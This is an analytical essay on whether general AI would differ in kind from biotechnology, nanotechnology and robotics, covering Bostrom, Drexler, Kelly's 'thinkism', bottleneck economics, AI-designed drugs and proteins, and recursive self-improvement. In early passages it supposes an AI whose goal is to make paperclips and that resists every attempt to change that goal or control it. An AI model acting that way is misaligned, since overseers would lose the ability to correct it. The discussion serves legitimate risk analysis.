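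Bostrom says superintelligence could be an autonomous agent rather than a mere tool. He uses "autonomous" narrowly, to mean taking the initiative and making plans. In one sense bacteria are already more autonomous than any computer program, because they find food and avoid poisons without direction, and they don't stop when somebody turns off the power. But they cannot foresee a threat, such as a technician about to sterilise their dish, and plan to avoid it.

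An artificial mind also need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal might be to serve people, or it might be to make as many paperclips as possible and resist every attempt to change that goal. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the drug kills the others and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Doctors can make this less likely by giving several drugs at once, and bacteria cannot anticipate the treatment, whereas a machine with a goal and the ability to plan might anticipate attempts to control it.

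Motives also make AI harder to forecast. Yudkowsky imagines someone who reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This person has forgotten to ask whether the superintelligence would want to bake them. Yudkowsky finds the same mistake in predictions that AI will kill everyone and in predictions that it will cure disease. Forecasts about assemblers don't have this problem, because only the people using the assemblers have motives.

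Bostrom's last feature is that artificial minds may have a psychology unlike ours, and may make mistakes that no human would. Assemblers and bacteria have no psychology, so this difference mainly separates AI from enhanced humans. Yudkowsky argues that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, but that people will still predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place. He cites an experiment (Barrett and Keil 1996) in which participants read stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When they answered questions about the stories or retold them, they still tended to treat Uncomp as if it were human.

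Three items on Bostrom's list apply to AI but not to engineered organisms or assemblers: inventing new designs, making plans, and having motives that guide the plans. All three come from an ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. People have that ability too, but they can't be copied quickly. Bacteria copy themselves easily but cannot plan. General AI would combine planning with easy copying to a degree that no existing organism or machine approaches. This is a good argument for the property claim, but it is little help in estimating how large the effects would be.

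### Universal constructors and universal computers

Someone who takes nanotechnology seriously can object that this argument favours thinking over making. A mature assembler would be about as general in making things as AI is in thinking, so if generality makes AI special, the assembler should be special too. Two mathematical results show where this objection is right and where it is wrong.

In 1936 Turing described simple imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape, each carrying out one kind of calculation. He showed that a universal machine could imitate any of the others if its tape held a description of that machine. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop is a universal machine, and its software is the description.

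In the late 1940s John von Neumann asked whether a machine could do the same for construction. His universal constructor reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from parts in its surroundings. For the constructor to reproduce, it needs two more devices:

1. A copier duplicates the description without acting on it.
2. A controller runs the constructor, then runs the copier, and then puts the new description into the new machine.

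If the description specifies the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the machine builds a second complete machine with its own instructions. The original machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in much the same way.

Both machines have limits. Turing proved that no machine can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. A constructor, like an assembler, can build only what its parts and tools allow. Within those limits, universal construction is as general as universal computation, so the objection is right about generality.

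Comparing the assembler with general AI is a mistake. Turing's machine needs a program, just as von Neumann's needs a description of what to build. A laptop can run any program, but that doesn't make it a general AI, and an assembler would be only as general in making things as a laptop is in calculating. General AI would be a particular program, not yet written, that could produce new programs and new descriptions.

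The need for a description is a severe limit in practice. Without one, a constructor could in principle build almost anything, but it would have almost no chance of building anything useful. Suppose a tiny component has 100 positions and each can hold any of 10 kinds of atom, giving 10^100 possible arrangements. A machine that had built a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^29, a negligible fraction. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a Toyota Corolla, arguing that hardly any of the ways to arrange its atoms would produce a working car.

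Designs can arise without a mind, as the ribosome did through natural selection. Von Neumann saw that his machine could evolve as well, because a copying error in a part of the description not needed for reproduction would pass to its descendants. But evolution took more than three billion years to get from the first cells to engineers. The better reply to the objection is therefore that minds supply useful designs far faster, which was Vinge's point about imagining things before trying them.

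General AI also depends on the ability to build things. A design changes nothing until somebody builds it, and an AI program needs chips from some of the most complicated factories in the world. In one respect, construction is more powerful than computation, because a universal constructor with the right description could build a computer, whereas a universal computer with the right program can only print a description of a constructor. Given a complete description of a human brain, a sufficiently capable constructor might even build a mind that nobody understood.

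Assemblers and general AI could each be used without the other. Human engineers could design products for assemblers to build, and ordinary factories could build what general AI designed. But general AI can find out what is worth building, which an assembler cannot do. Whether general AI would therefore change the world more than assemblers depends on whether good designs are scarcer than the means to build and test them.

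### Drexler's alternative of AI services

Drexler, who conceived the assembler, has disputed the usual picture of superintelligence as a single rational agent pursuing a goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk to a conference of effective altruists, Drexler (2018) argued that early writers imagined it this way because they had no advanced AI to study and started from the intelligent actors they knew, who were people.

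Drexler thought that by 2018 people could look at real AI systems. Research teams develop these systems, and each uses limited time and resources to perform a task for somebody. Drexler calls such tasks services. He expects AI services to spread until they can do nearly everything people can do, at a superhuman level, including developing new services. Together they would be as general as AGI, but no single agent would need to be in charge of them.

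This picture still includes a form of self-improvement. AI research consists of many fairly narrow technical tasks, and developers can automate them one after another. As an early example, Drexler pointed to programs that designed neural networks better than human designers. AI technology would improve faster and faster as developers automated more of the work, but no system would have to be trying to make itself more intelligent.

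His clearest example of superintelligence without an agent is a translation system. Knowing a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives would help such a system translate a chemistry textbook or a novel well. It could know more about all of these than any person and still do nothing but translate. He also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, but they call an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, even if the expert never learns anything new. A company could likewise train a highly competent system and then sell a version that no longer learns.

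Drexler accepted that some AI systems would be agents, and he expected many of them to be useful. A self-driving car is an agent because it plans and acts towards a goal. But he expected agents' tasks to have limits. A military commander, for example, would ask an AI planner for several strategies and choose between them, because people in power don't want to give it up. He therefore worried more about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself, although he accepted that a system trained to make money and left to act freely on the internet could cause serious trouble.

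If Drexler is right, AI would still speed up invention and help improve itself, and people could still copy it. But the autonomy and strange motives on Bostrom's list would be design choices for particular products. Drexler tries to keep the useful abilities and leave out the part that acts by itself, much as he did earlier with nanotechnology when he replaced free-living replicators with factories.

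Bostrom might not count a set of AI services as superintelligence. He says that companies and the scientific community don't qualify, although they do things no individual could, because they are not integrated enough to be an intellect. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But he allows that a superintelligence could run on a group of networked computers. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how closely owners would connect their AI services and whether they would put one system in charge of the rest.

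AI developments since 2018 partly support Drexler. He doubted that it made sense to train one system to do everything, because he could not see what single reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots. Language models have since learned a good deal of chemistry and Greek, largely by predicting text, so general systems were easier to train than he expected. But he also predicted that AI systems would become good at judging what people would find objectionable, and language models can often do this.

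An audience member asked whether a system that combined general learning with broad competence would be more useful than separate services. Drexler replied that agents are great, and that what matters is their kind and scope. This doesn't fully answer the question, because if companies earn more by giving agents wider scope, they have a reason to keep loosening the limits that make his view reassuring. Leaders may insist on making the biggest decisions themselves, but they are much less likely to insist on making thousands of small ones.

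### AI that falls short of superintelligence

Even if Bostrom is right about superintelligence, his claims may not apply to less capable systems. Bostrom doesn't count Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as a superintelligence because it was good at only one thing. General AI is broader than Deep Blue, but it only has to match people, not far outperform them as a superintelligence would.

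Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in some deeper way. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence imagined the weak form, but that the strong form was the better guide to life after the Singularity. A general AI that people copied and ran at high speed would be superhuman only in the weak sense. Its effects could still be enormous, but they would be more like the effects of having many more scientists, which economists know how to think about.

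Some of the features Bostrom lists don't depend on superintelligence. Companies already run many copies of the same language model, and these models make mistakes that a similarly knowledgeable person would be unlikely to make, such as citing court cases that don't exist. But an AI only as good as a competent engineer would not be the last invention anyone needed. That feature and the others on Bostrom's list follow only if human-level AI would soon lead to much better AI.

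Ben Goertzel, who works on building general AI, accepts that assumption. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, thinks the gap will be considerably shorter. But he objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that terrible outcomes are possible and then often write as if they had shown them to be likely. He also says they treat the dangers of systems that maximise a reward as dangers of AI in general.

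Goertzel was criticising Bostrom's later book, and the 2003 list is more careful. Bostrom states only three of its eight features without qualification. He says that advanced AI would speed up other fields, that it would lead to better AI, and that people could easily copy it. Assemblers or engineered organisms share each of these at least in part. He describes the features that belong most clearly to AI only as possible, saying that artificial minds are "potentially" autonomous and "need not" have humanlike motives. The possibility of such features is enough to justify his warning against relying on past technologies, but a forecast that AI will differ from them in kind would also need evidence that these features are likely.

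## Whether thinking is what holds biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics back

If better reasoning would quickly yield the other three technologies, general AI is a different kind of technology, because anyone who had it would soon have the rest. But if progress depends mainly on experiments, materials, clinical trials and machines, general AI is another powerful technology whose effects are limited by the available laboratories and factories. The two sides agree that science needs both thinking and physical work. They disagree about which is scarcer, and the answer may differ for a cancer drug, a new alloy and a robot's hand.

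### Kelly on "thinkism"

Sceptics' favourite word for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems is "thinkism", which comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine. He used it in *Thinkism*, a post he wrote for his blog, The Technium, in about 2008. He was replying to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out within hours how to design proteins, orders some by email, and two days later has a tiny device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

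Kelly thought very little would happen the day after such an AI appeared. It could not find out why cells age by reading everything biologists have written, because they have not yet collected the data needed to answer the question. Cells grow only so fast, and experiments on animals and people take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

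Kelly (2017) argued that running experiments on a computer would not free an AI from real-world testing, because a simulation runs faster than the thing it imitates only by leaving something out. Somebody then has to check, at real speed, that the missing details don't matter. He accepted that simulations help scientists choose promising experiments and that AI would speed up science, but he disagreed with people who expect nearly instant results.

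His point about simulations is strongest in biology, where nobody knows in advance which details matter. Engineers, by contrast, understand the physics of a bridge well enough to rely on a simulation without building a trial bridge each time. They had to check their methods against real bridges at first, but have used them on thousands since.

Sometimes the data exist but conflict. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a genetic variant that a 2011 paper linked to patients' response to the diabetes drug metformin. A year later, another team tested the variant in people at risk of diabetes and found no such link. Researchers then pooled five groups of patients and concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. Reasoning could not have produced that answer without data from patients, which supports Kelly. But the last team combined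 existing data instead of starting a new study, and AI could do much more of that kind of work.

### The bottleneck formula

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and engineers still use the formula that came out of it. Suppose that a share s of the work goes k times faster and the rest stays the same. The whole job then speeds up by

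1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

In a 100-week research project with 80 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks of laboratory work, s is 0.8. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the 80 weeks shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 20.8 weeks, which is 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 20 weeks of laboratory work, so the project could never be more than 5 times faster.

The limit is much lower for drugs. A ten-year programme that includes six years of clinical trials would still take six years if AI made everything except the trials instant, so it would be at most 1.67 times as fast.

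Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine within about two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. An AI that did the design instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months. This comparison slightly understates the role of thinking, because Moderna's scientists could work so fast only after years of earlier research, much of which was thinking.

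### Economists on weak links

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to research budgets. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on instruments, buildings, materials and other non-staff costs. Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely good at everything this third now pays for, research would go 2.25 times faster, assuming fairly strong bottlenecks. The simple formula gives 1.5, but Jones also lets the laboratory spend the money it saves on the remaining work, which speeds that work up by another factor of 1.5. If AI improved only half of the non-staff work, since it cannot replace a microscope or a building, research would go 1.44 times faster.

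The gains become large only when AI also takes over researchers' tasks. In the same model, infinitely capable machines that took over a quarter of those tasks would make research four times faster. If they took over nine-tenths, research would be 225 times faster. Jones counts a tenfold speed-up as transformative, and by his formula the machines would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks to achieve it.

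The larger figures depend on the assumptions that money can speed up the remaining work and that every instrument is infinitely productive. Money can hire more technicians, but it can't make a mouse age faster, so the simple formula is a better guide for work that consists of waiting. Jones himself expects a superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly.

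Other economists apply the idea to the whole economy and call the slowest tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. On this account, most of the gain comes from moving machines into jobs that people used to do, and little comes from making them better at jobs they already do.

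Jones and Tonetti project that economic growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, they project that growth will explode, but not until around 2060. They describe the paper as preliminary, and they measured which tasks businesses had automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) also concludes that growth speeds up only after people have automated the vast majority of the weak links.

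Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between the two camps. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, while Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30%, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come earlier than the economists are willing to imagine. Both forecasts allow for bottlenecks, and much of the disagreement is over how soon AI will be able to do the tasks that now cause them. The answer depends on progress in AI and robots, and a model based on the years since 1950 can't settle it.

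### How better reasoning could save experiments

Amodei, who forecasts a century of advances in biology within a decade, still agrees with the sceptics on much. He lists things that can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complicated systems, the need for other people's permission, and the laws of physics. He also uses Kelly's example of particle physics, where he doubts that superintelligence would help much without data from a bigger accelerator.

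But he thinks that intelligence can work around most of these limits, given time. Biologists might develop cell cultures they can use to answer questions that now require live animals, or instruments that collect data nobody can collect today. The 20 weeks of laboratory work in the example above would then shrink too. The formula assumes a fixed list of steps, but a good scientist often makes progress by finding a way to skip one.

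He blames much of the length of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug, he says, prolongs life by a few months, and doctors need a huge trial to tell such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Better-designed drugs could therefore shorten trials. This would help least with ageing, where doctors have to wait decades to see whether a treatment prolongs life, unless somebody finds an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

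Better reasoning could also reduce failures. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. If AI chose candidates well enough that half succeeded, patients would get five times as many new drugs from the same number of trials. The bottleneck formula would not capture this gain, because no single drug would arrive any sooner.

A company could also run more programmes at once. A hundred six-year programmes run in parallel would finish in six years, if there are enough patients, doctors and money for all of them. Amodei's forecast relies on parallel work, which helps less when scientists are still trying to understand a disease and each experiment depends on the last.

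The reply to Kelly is strongest as a claim about needing fewer experiments, and that claim can be tested. If present AI systems are already good at predicting what will work, their designs should fail less often than designs made by people.

### Proteins and genomes

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the earliest large success. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered it in a contest whose organisers hold back newly measured structures until the teams have submitted predictions. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Measuring a single structure could take a biologist months or years. AlphaFold replaced such experiments with calculation on a very large scale.

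It could do so because biologists had been publishing structures since the 1970s, and DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 of them. Few areas of biology have a dataset so large, clean and relevant. The scenario that Kelly mocked began with cracking the protein problem. An AI system has now done much of that, but nanotechnology did not follow within days.

Biologists have since moved from predicting natural proteins to designing new things. In September 2025 King and colleagues reported, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Nobody had shown before that AI could write a whole working genome. But about 95% of the designs failed, and only laboratory tests could show which ones worked.

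Language models have begun to do similar work with proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports Anthropic's claim, based on its own results, that its model Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets and that it did better than human experts on some targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* adds that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in fields where people can check an answer quickly, and that progress is slower in the life sciences because checking is more complicated and expensive there.

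AI may also save time on the routine work between discoveries. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Anthropic expects AI agents to matter more there than in the discoveries themselves. If so, the gains would be real, but the bottleneck formula would fully apply to them.

### Drugs in clinical trials

Drug trials are the best test of whether AI reduces failures. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, and phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether it works. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 out of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate for the industry. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 had passed, about the same rate as for other drugs.

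These are small numbers, and companies may have been choosing easy cases. If the pattern holds, AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but it is not yet better than people at knowing which biological process to interfere with. Mistakes about which process to target cause most of the expensive failures, and avoiding them depends on data about sick people that often does not exist.

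The drug rentosertib shows that AI can speed up drug design, but that testing in people still takes years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design a molecule for it. The company reached a candidate in about 18 months, a step that often takes three or four years. Human testing began in late 2021, and the first full phase 2 results came out in June 2025, from a 12-week trial of 71 patients. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Each of those two groups had fewer than 20 people, so the company still needs a much larger trial before anyone can be confident that the drug works.

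Other drugs developed using AI have gone further or been dropped. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, met its main goals in two phase 3 trials. In the same year Recursion, another company known for its use of AI, dropped a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels. Early signs of benefit had faded with another year of patient data, more or less as Kelly would have expected.

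### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they all tried the same set of demanding laboratory tasks without human help. One group of 77 could use the leading language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

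Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the main sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

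Most people would have expected a larger effect, because language models had been scoring better than experts on written biology tests. Participants had difficulty partly because they had to learn physical techniques that are hard to put into words, and partly because the AI often gave wrong answers to the more technical questions. Because of those errors, we can't infer from the trial how much a perfect adviser would have helped. The trial also used mid-2025 models, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a similar one with this year's much stronger models.

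The result is a poor basis for forecasting what would happen if general AI directed a laboratory, because an experienced technician following an AI's instructions is in a very different position from a beginner who has to work out which bottle to pick up.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its own biology laboratory. The company says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude found a new enzyme system with only high-level direction from its scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a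 string of short repeats next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria, an arrangement that looks like CRISPR.

Biologists already knew about the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an extra protein beside the enzyme. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. A team at Stanford had independently described a similar system.

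A few days later, a biologist in Copenhagen questioned how independent the discovery was. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, names him as Mestre and says that his group had studied the system for four years but had not yet published. He worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on what his group had typed. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' input, that its biologists had no access to that input, and that it knew of no published work describing the system.

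Nobody outside the company can easily check that reply, so the question of credit remains open, but the question about bottlenecks doesn't depend on it. Even if Claude noticed the DNA without help, it cut a search of weeks or months to less than a day, and people then had to do every experiment by hand. With CRISPR, decades passed between noticing an odd stretch of DNA and turning it into a tool. The Copenhagen group's four years of unpublished work suggest that noticing this stretch was a small part of understanding it.

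### Automated materials laboratories

In materials science, AI has produced candidate materials far faster than anyone can make them. In 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions of 2.2 million new crystals from a system called GNoME, and identified about 380,000 as the most likely to be stable. These predictions do not identify which crystals would make better batteries. Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a sample in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

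A laboratory in Berkeley tried to remove the next bottleneck by having robots make the materials. Its A-Lab mixed powders, heated them, measured the products with X-rays and used AI to choose what to try next. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds while running continuously for 17 days, whereas a human chemist might spend months on one.

Other chemists went through the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials (Leeman et al., 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the lab had probably made a known compound with its atoms mixed up at random, while the software reported a new one with its atoms in order. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, defended it as a demonstration of what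 an automated laboratory could do, but accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray patterns better.

This case fits poorly with Kelly's view. The robots did the slow physical work quickly enough, and the problem was in interpreting the results, which is thinking. Better AI would presumably have spotted the mistake. The case fits equally poorly with the view that AI will replace experiments, because without the measurements nobody would have known there was a mistake.

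It is harder to tell whether thinking is what holds molecular nanotechnology back, because there is so little evidence. Assemblers have not been proven possible, but if they are, a shortage of thinking might explain why nobody has built one. Drexler had no worked-out route from existing tools to the first assembler, and a much better engineer might find one. But in 2006 the National Research Council complained that the field lacked experiments rather than ideas. Even a superintelligence that could design nanofactories would still need to test a real one to learn how often it puts a molecule in the wrong place.

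### Mathematics, where nothing has to be built

Biology and mathematics are advancing at different rates, which suggests that thinking is not the main limit on AI's usefulness. Biologists, unlike mathematicians, have to wait for cells to grow.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains problems at the level of professional research. When the tier opened in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had meanwhile corrected Tier 4 and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections could hardly explain a rise of that size.

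AI systems are also working on problems that nobody has solved yet. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996, and in August 2026 Anthropic said that AI agents were helping to solve several of them a month. By comparison, a six-year set of drug trials that began when Tier 4 opened would be less than a quarter finished by now.

Software is similar. Oettl points out that testing a new drug or chip requires a physical process, while an AI system can write, test and rewrite a program thousands of times on a computer. Quick checking lets AI finish more work in such fields. It also lets developers train AI on them, because a model can attempt a problem millions of times and learn from each result. Present AI may therefore be worse at biology than at mathematics partly because it has had less of this training, and not only because biology needs experiments.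 If so, some of the gap should close as AI improves, though the part caused by the time it takes to run experiments on cells and patients would remain.

### Robots in 2026

Thinking is harder to separate from physical work in robotics, because a robot has to think while it moves and handles objects. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that progress in the fine motor skills that smart robots need has lagged significantly behind generative AI. Most industrial robots still repeat a few programmed movements in places that engineers have arranged for them.

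General-purpose robots are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In one of the longest factory trials, at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot did one useful task, loading more than 90,000 metal parts over about eleven months, according to its maker, Figure. In January 2026 Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said that its Atlas robots would start sorting parts in its factories in 2028 and assembling them by 2030. Because Hyundai wants to sell robots, this schedule is unlikely to be too cautious.

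Homes are harder for robots to work in than factories. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot NEO in October 2025, it offered to have an employee control the robot remotely for any chore it had not learned. Late that year, the winning entry in a contest on 50 simulated household chores earned only about a quarter of the available points, including partial credit.

Remote control also gives a rough way to tell whether hardware or software is holding robots back. In 2024 researchers at Stanford built Mobile ALOHA, a pair of arms on a wheeled base that cost about $32,000. It could cook a three-course meal with a person guiding the arms, but the same hardware working alone could do only a handful of tasks that people had first demonstrated to it. For many chores, then, software is the limit, and better AI could get much more out of existing machines. Better reasoning would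 probably help robotics sooner than biotechnology or nanotechnology.

A shortage of training data may still delay robotics. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are wrong to train robots mainly on video. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and video records none of what they detect. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, has pointed out that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that no comparable store of data on movement exists. Someone has to collect that data with real robots or make simulations good enough to supply it, and Kelly's point about what simulations leave out applies to the second option. General AI might need far less data, just as a teenager can learn to drive in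 a few dozen hours, but no current system comes close to that.

Reliability is a further problem, because small errors add up. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a fifty-step chore only about 61% of the time. A chatbot's user can ignore a bad answer, but a robot that drops a pan of hot oil can burn someone. Even with perfect software, the robots would still have to be manufactured. Hyundai plans a factory that could make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, while the world's carmakers build tens of millions of vehicles a year.

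Better robots would also speed up biotechnology and nanotechnology, because much laboratory work is mixing, moving and measuring. Suppose that half of the 20 weeks in the earlier example is handling and half is waiting for cells to grow. If robots did the handling ten times faster and AI did the thinking a hundred times faster, the project would take 11.8 weeks instead of 100, which is about 8.5 times faster. Ten of those weeks would be spent waiting for the cells.

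## Whether AI improving AI differs from machines or organisms copying themselves

The figure of 11.8 weeks assumes that the AI is no better at the end of the project than at the start. Many people who think general AI would be different in kind expect it to keep improving, because AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then be better at that research. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this process, called recursive self-improvement, whereas Joy's grouping of dangerous technologies depends on self-replication.

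Copying a machine or organism only makes more of it, while improving an AI makes it better at its job. If that job is to produce the next AI, improvement can raise the percentage growth rate, which copying alone cannot do. The two processes are easy to confuse because both build on their own output and both produce steeply rising curves.

### Growth by copying

A population of *E. coli* that doubles every twenty minutes doubles 72 times in a day, so one bacterium would become about 4.7 × 10^21. Each cell weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so together they would weigh about 4,700 tonnes. After a second day they would weigh more than 3,000 times as much as the Earth. In a real flask, the food runs out within hours and the growth stops.

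However many cells there are, their number still doubles every twenty minutes, because new cells divide no faster than their ancestors did. If an assembler copied itself every fifteen minutes, as Gubrud imagined, the number of assemblers would also double at a constant rate, though slightly faster.

Bacteria improve through natural selection, and the biologist Richard Lenski measured how fast. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks of sugar solution. After 50,000 generations, which took more than twenty years, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestors. One population also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical present in every flask from the beginning, but only after about 31,000 generations. The process is slow because most mutations do harm or make no difference.

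Engineers looking for improvements can go much faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The size of the gap means little, because bacterial growth and the amount of training a model needs are such different quantities. People also did most of the work on the algorithms, whereas the argument for an intelligence explosion is about what would happen if AI did it.

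### When improvement speeds itself up

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. According to a research note from METR (2026), some apply it whenever one model's abilities contribute to the next model, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for improvement without human help. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test between these extremes. To pass, a system must help produce a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue through a sequence of systems.

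Earlier technologies have had feedback too. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. But engineers still had to do much of the thinking in each round, and the number of engineers was limited. AI that could do all the research would remove that limit.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists put such an AI into the idea-production equation, in which new ideas depend on research effort R and the stock of existing ideas A. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, then research effort is computing power C multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of R gives:

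improvement per year = θ × (C × A)^λ × A^φ = θ × C^λ × A^(λ + φ)

Dividing by A turns this into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate = θ × C^λ × A^(λ + φ − 1)

If computing power stays the same, the growth rate rises with A only when λ + φ is greater than 1, which means that the extra research better AI can do outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. When the sum is exactly 1, AI improves at a steady exponential rate, much as bacteria multiply. When it is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though AI is still improving itself. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

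| λ + φ | First doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 1 year | 3 months |

In the bottom row, the doublings shorten so quickly that an unlimited number of them would fit into less than eight years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something would slow the process, but the equation might still describe a long period of rapid growth before then.

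Nobody knows whether the sum is above 1. The condition is the same as λ / (1 − φ) > 1, and economists can estimate that ratio by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort during a period of steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which makes the ratio exactly 1. But they also cite estimates of efficiency growth from 2.5-fold a year, for the largest models, to 10-fold. If effort still tripled, these would give ratios of about 0.8 and 2.1. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, but they give ratios both above and below 1, so they don't justify Good's certainty that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines.

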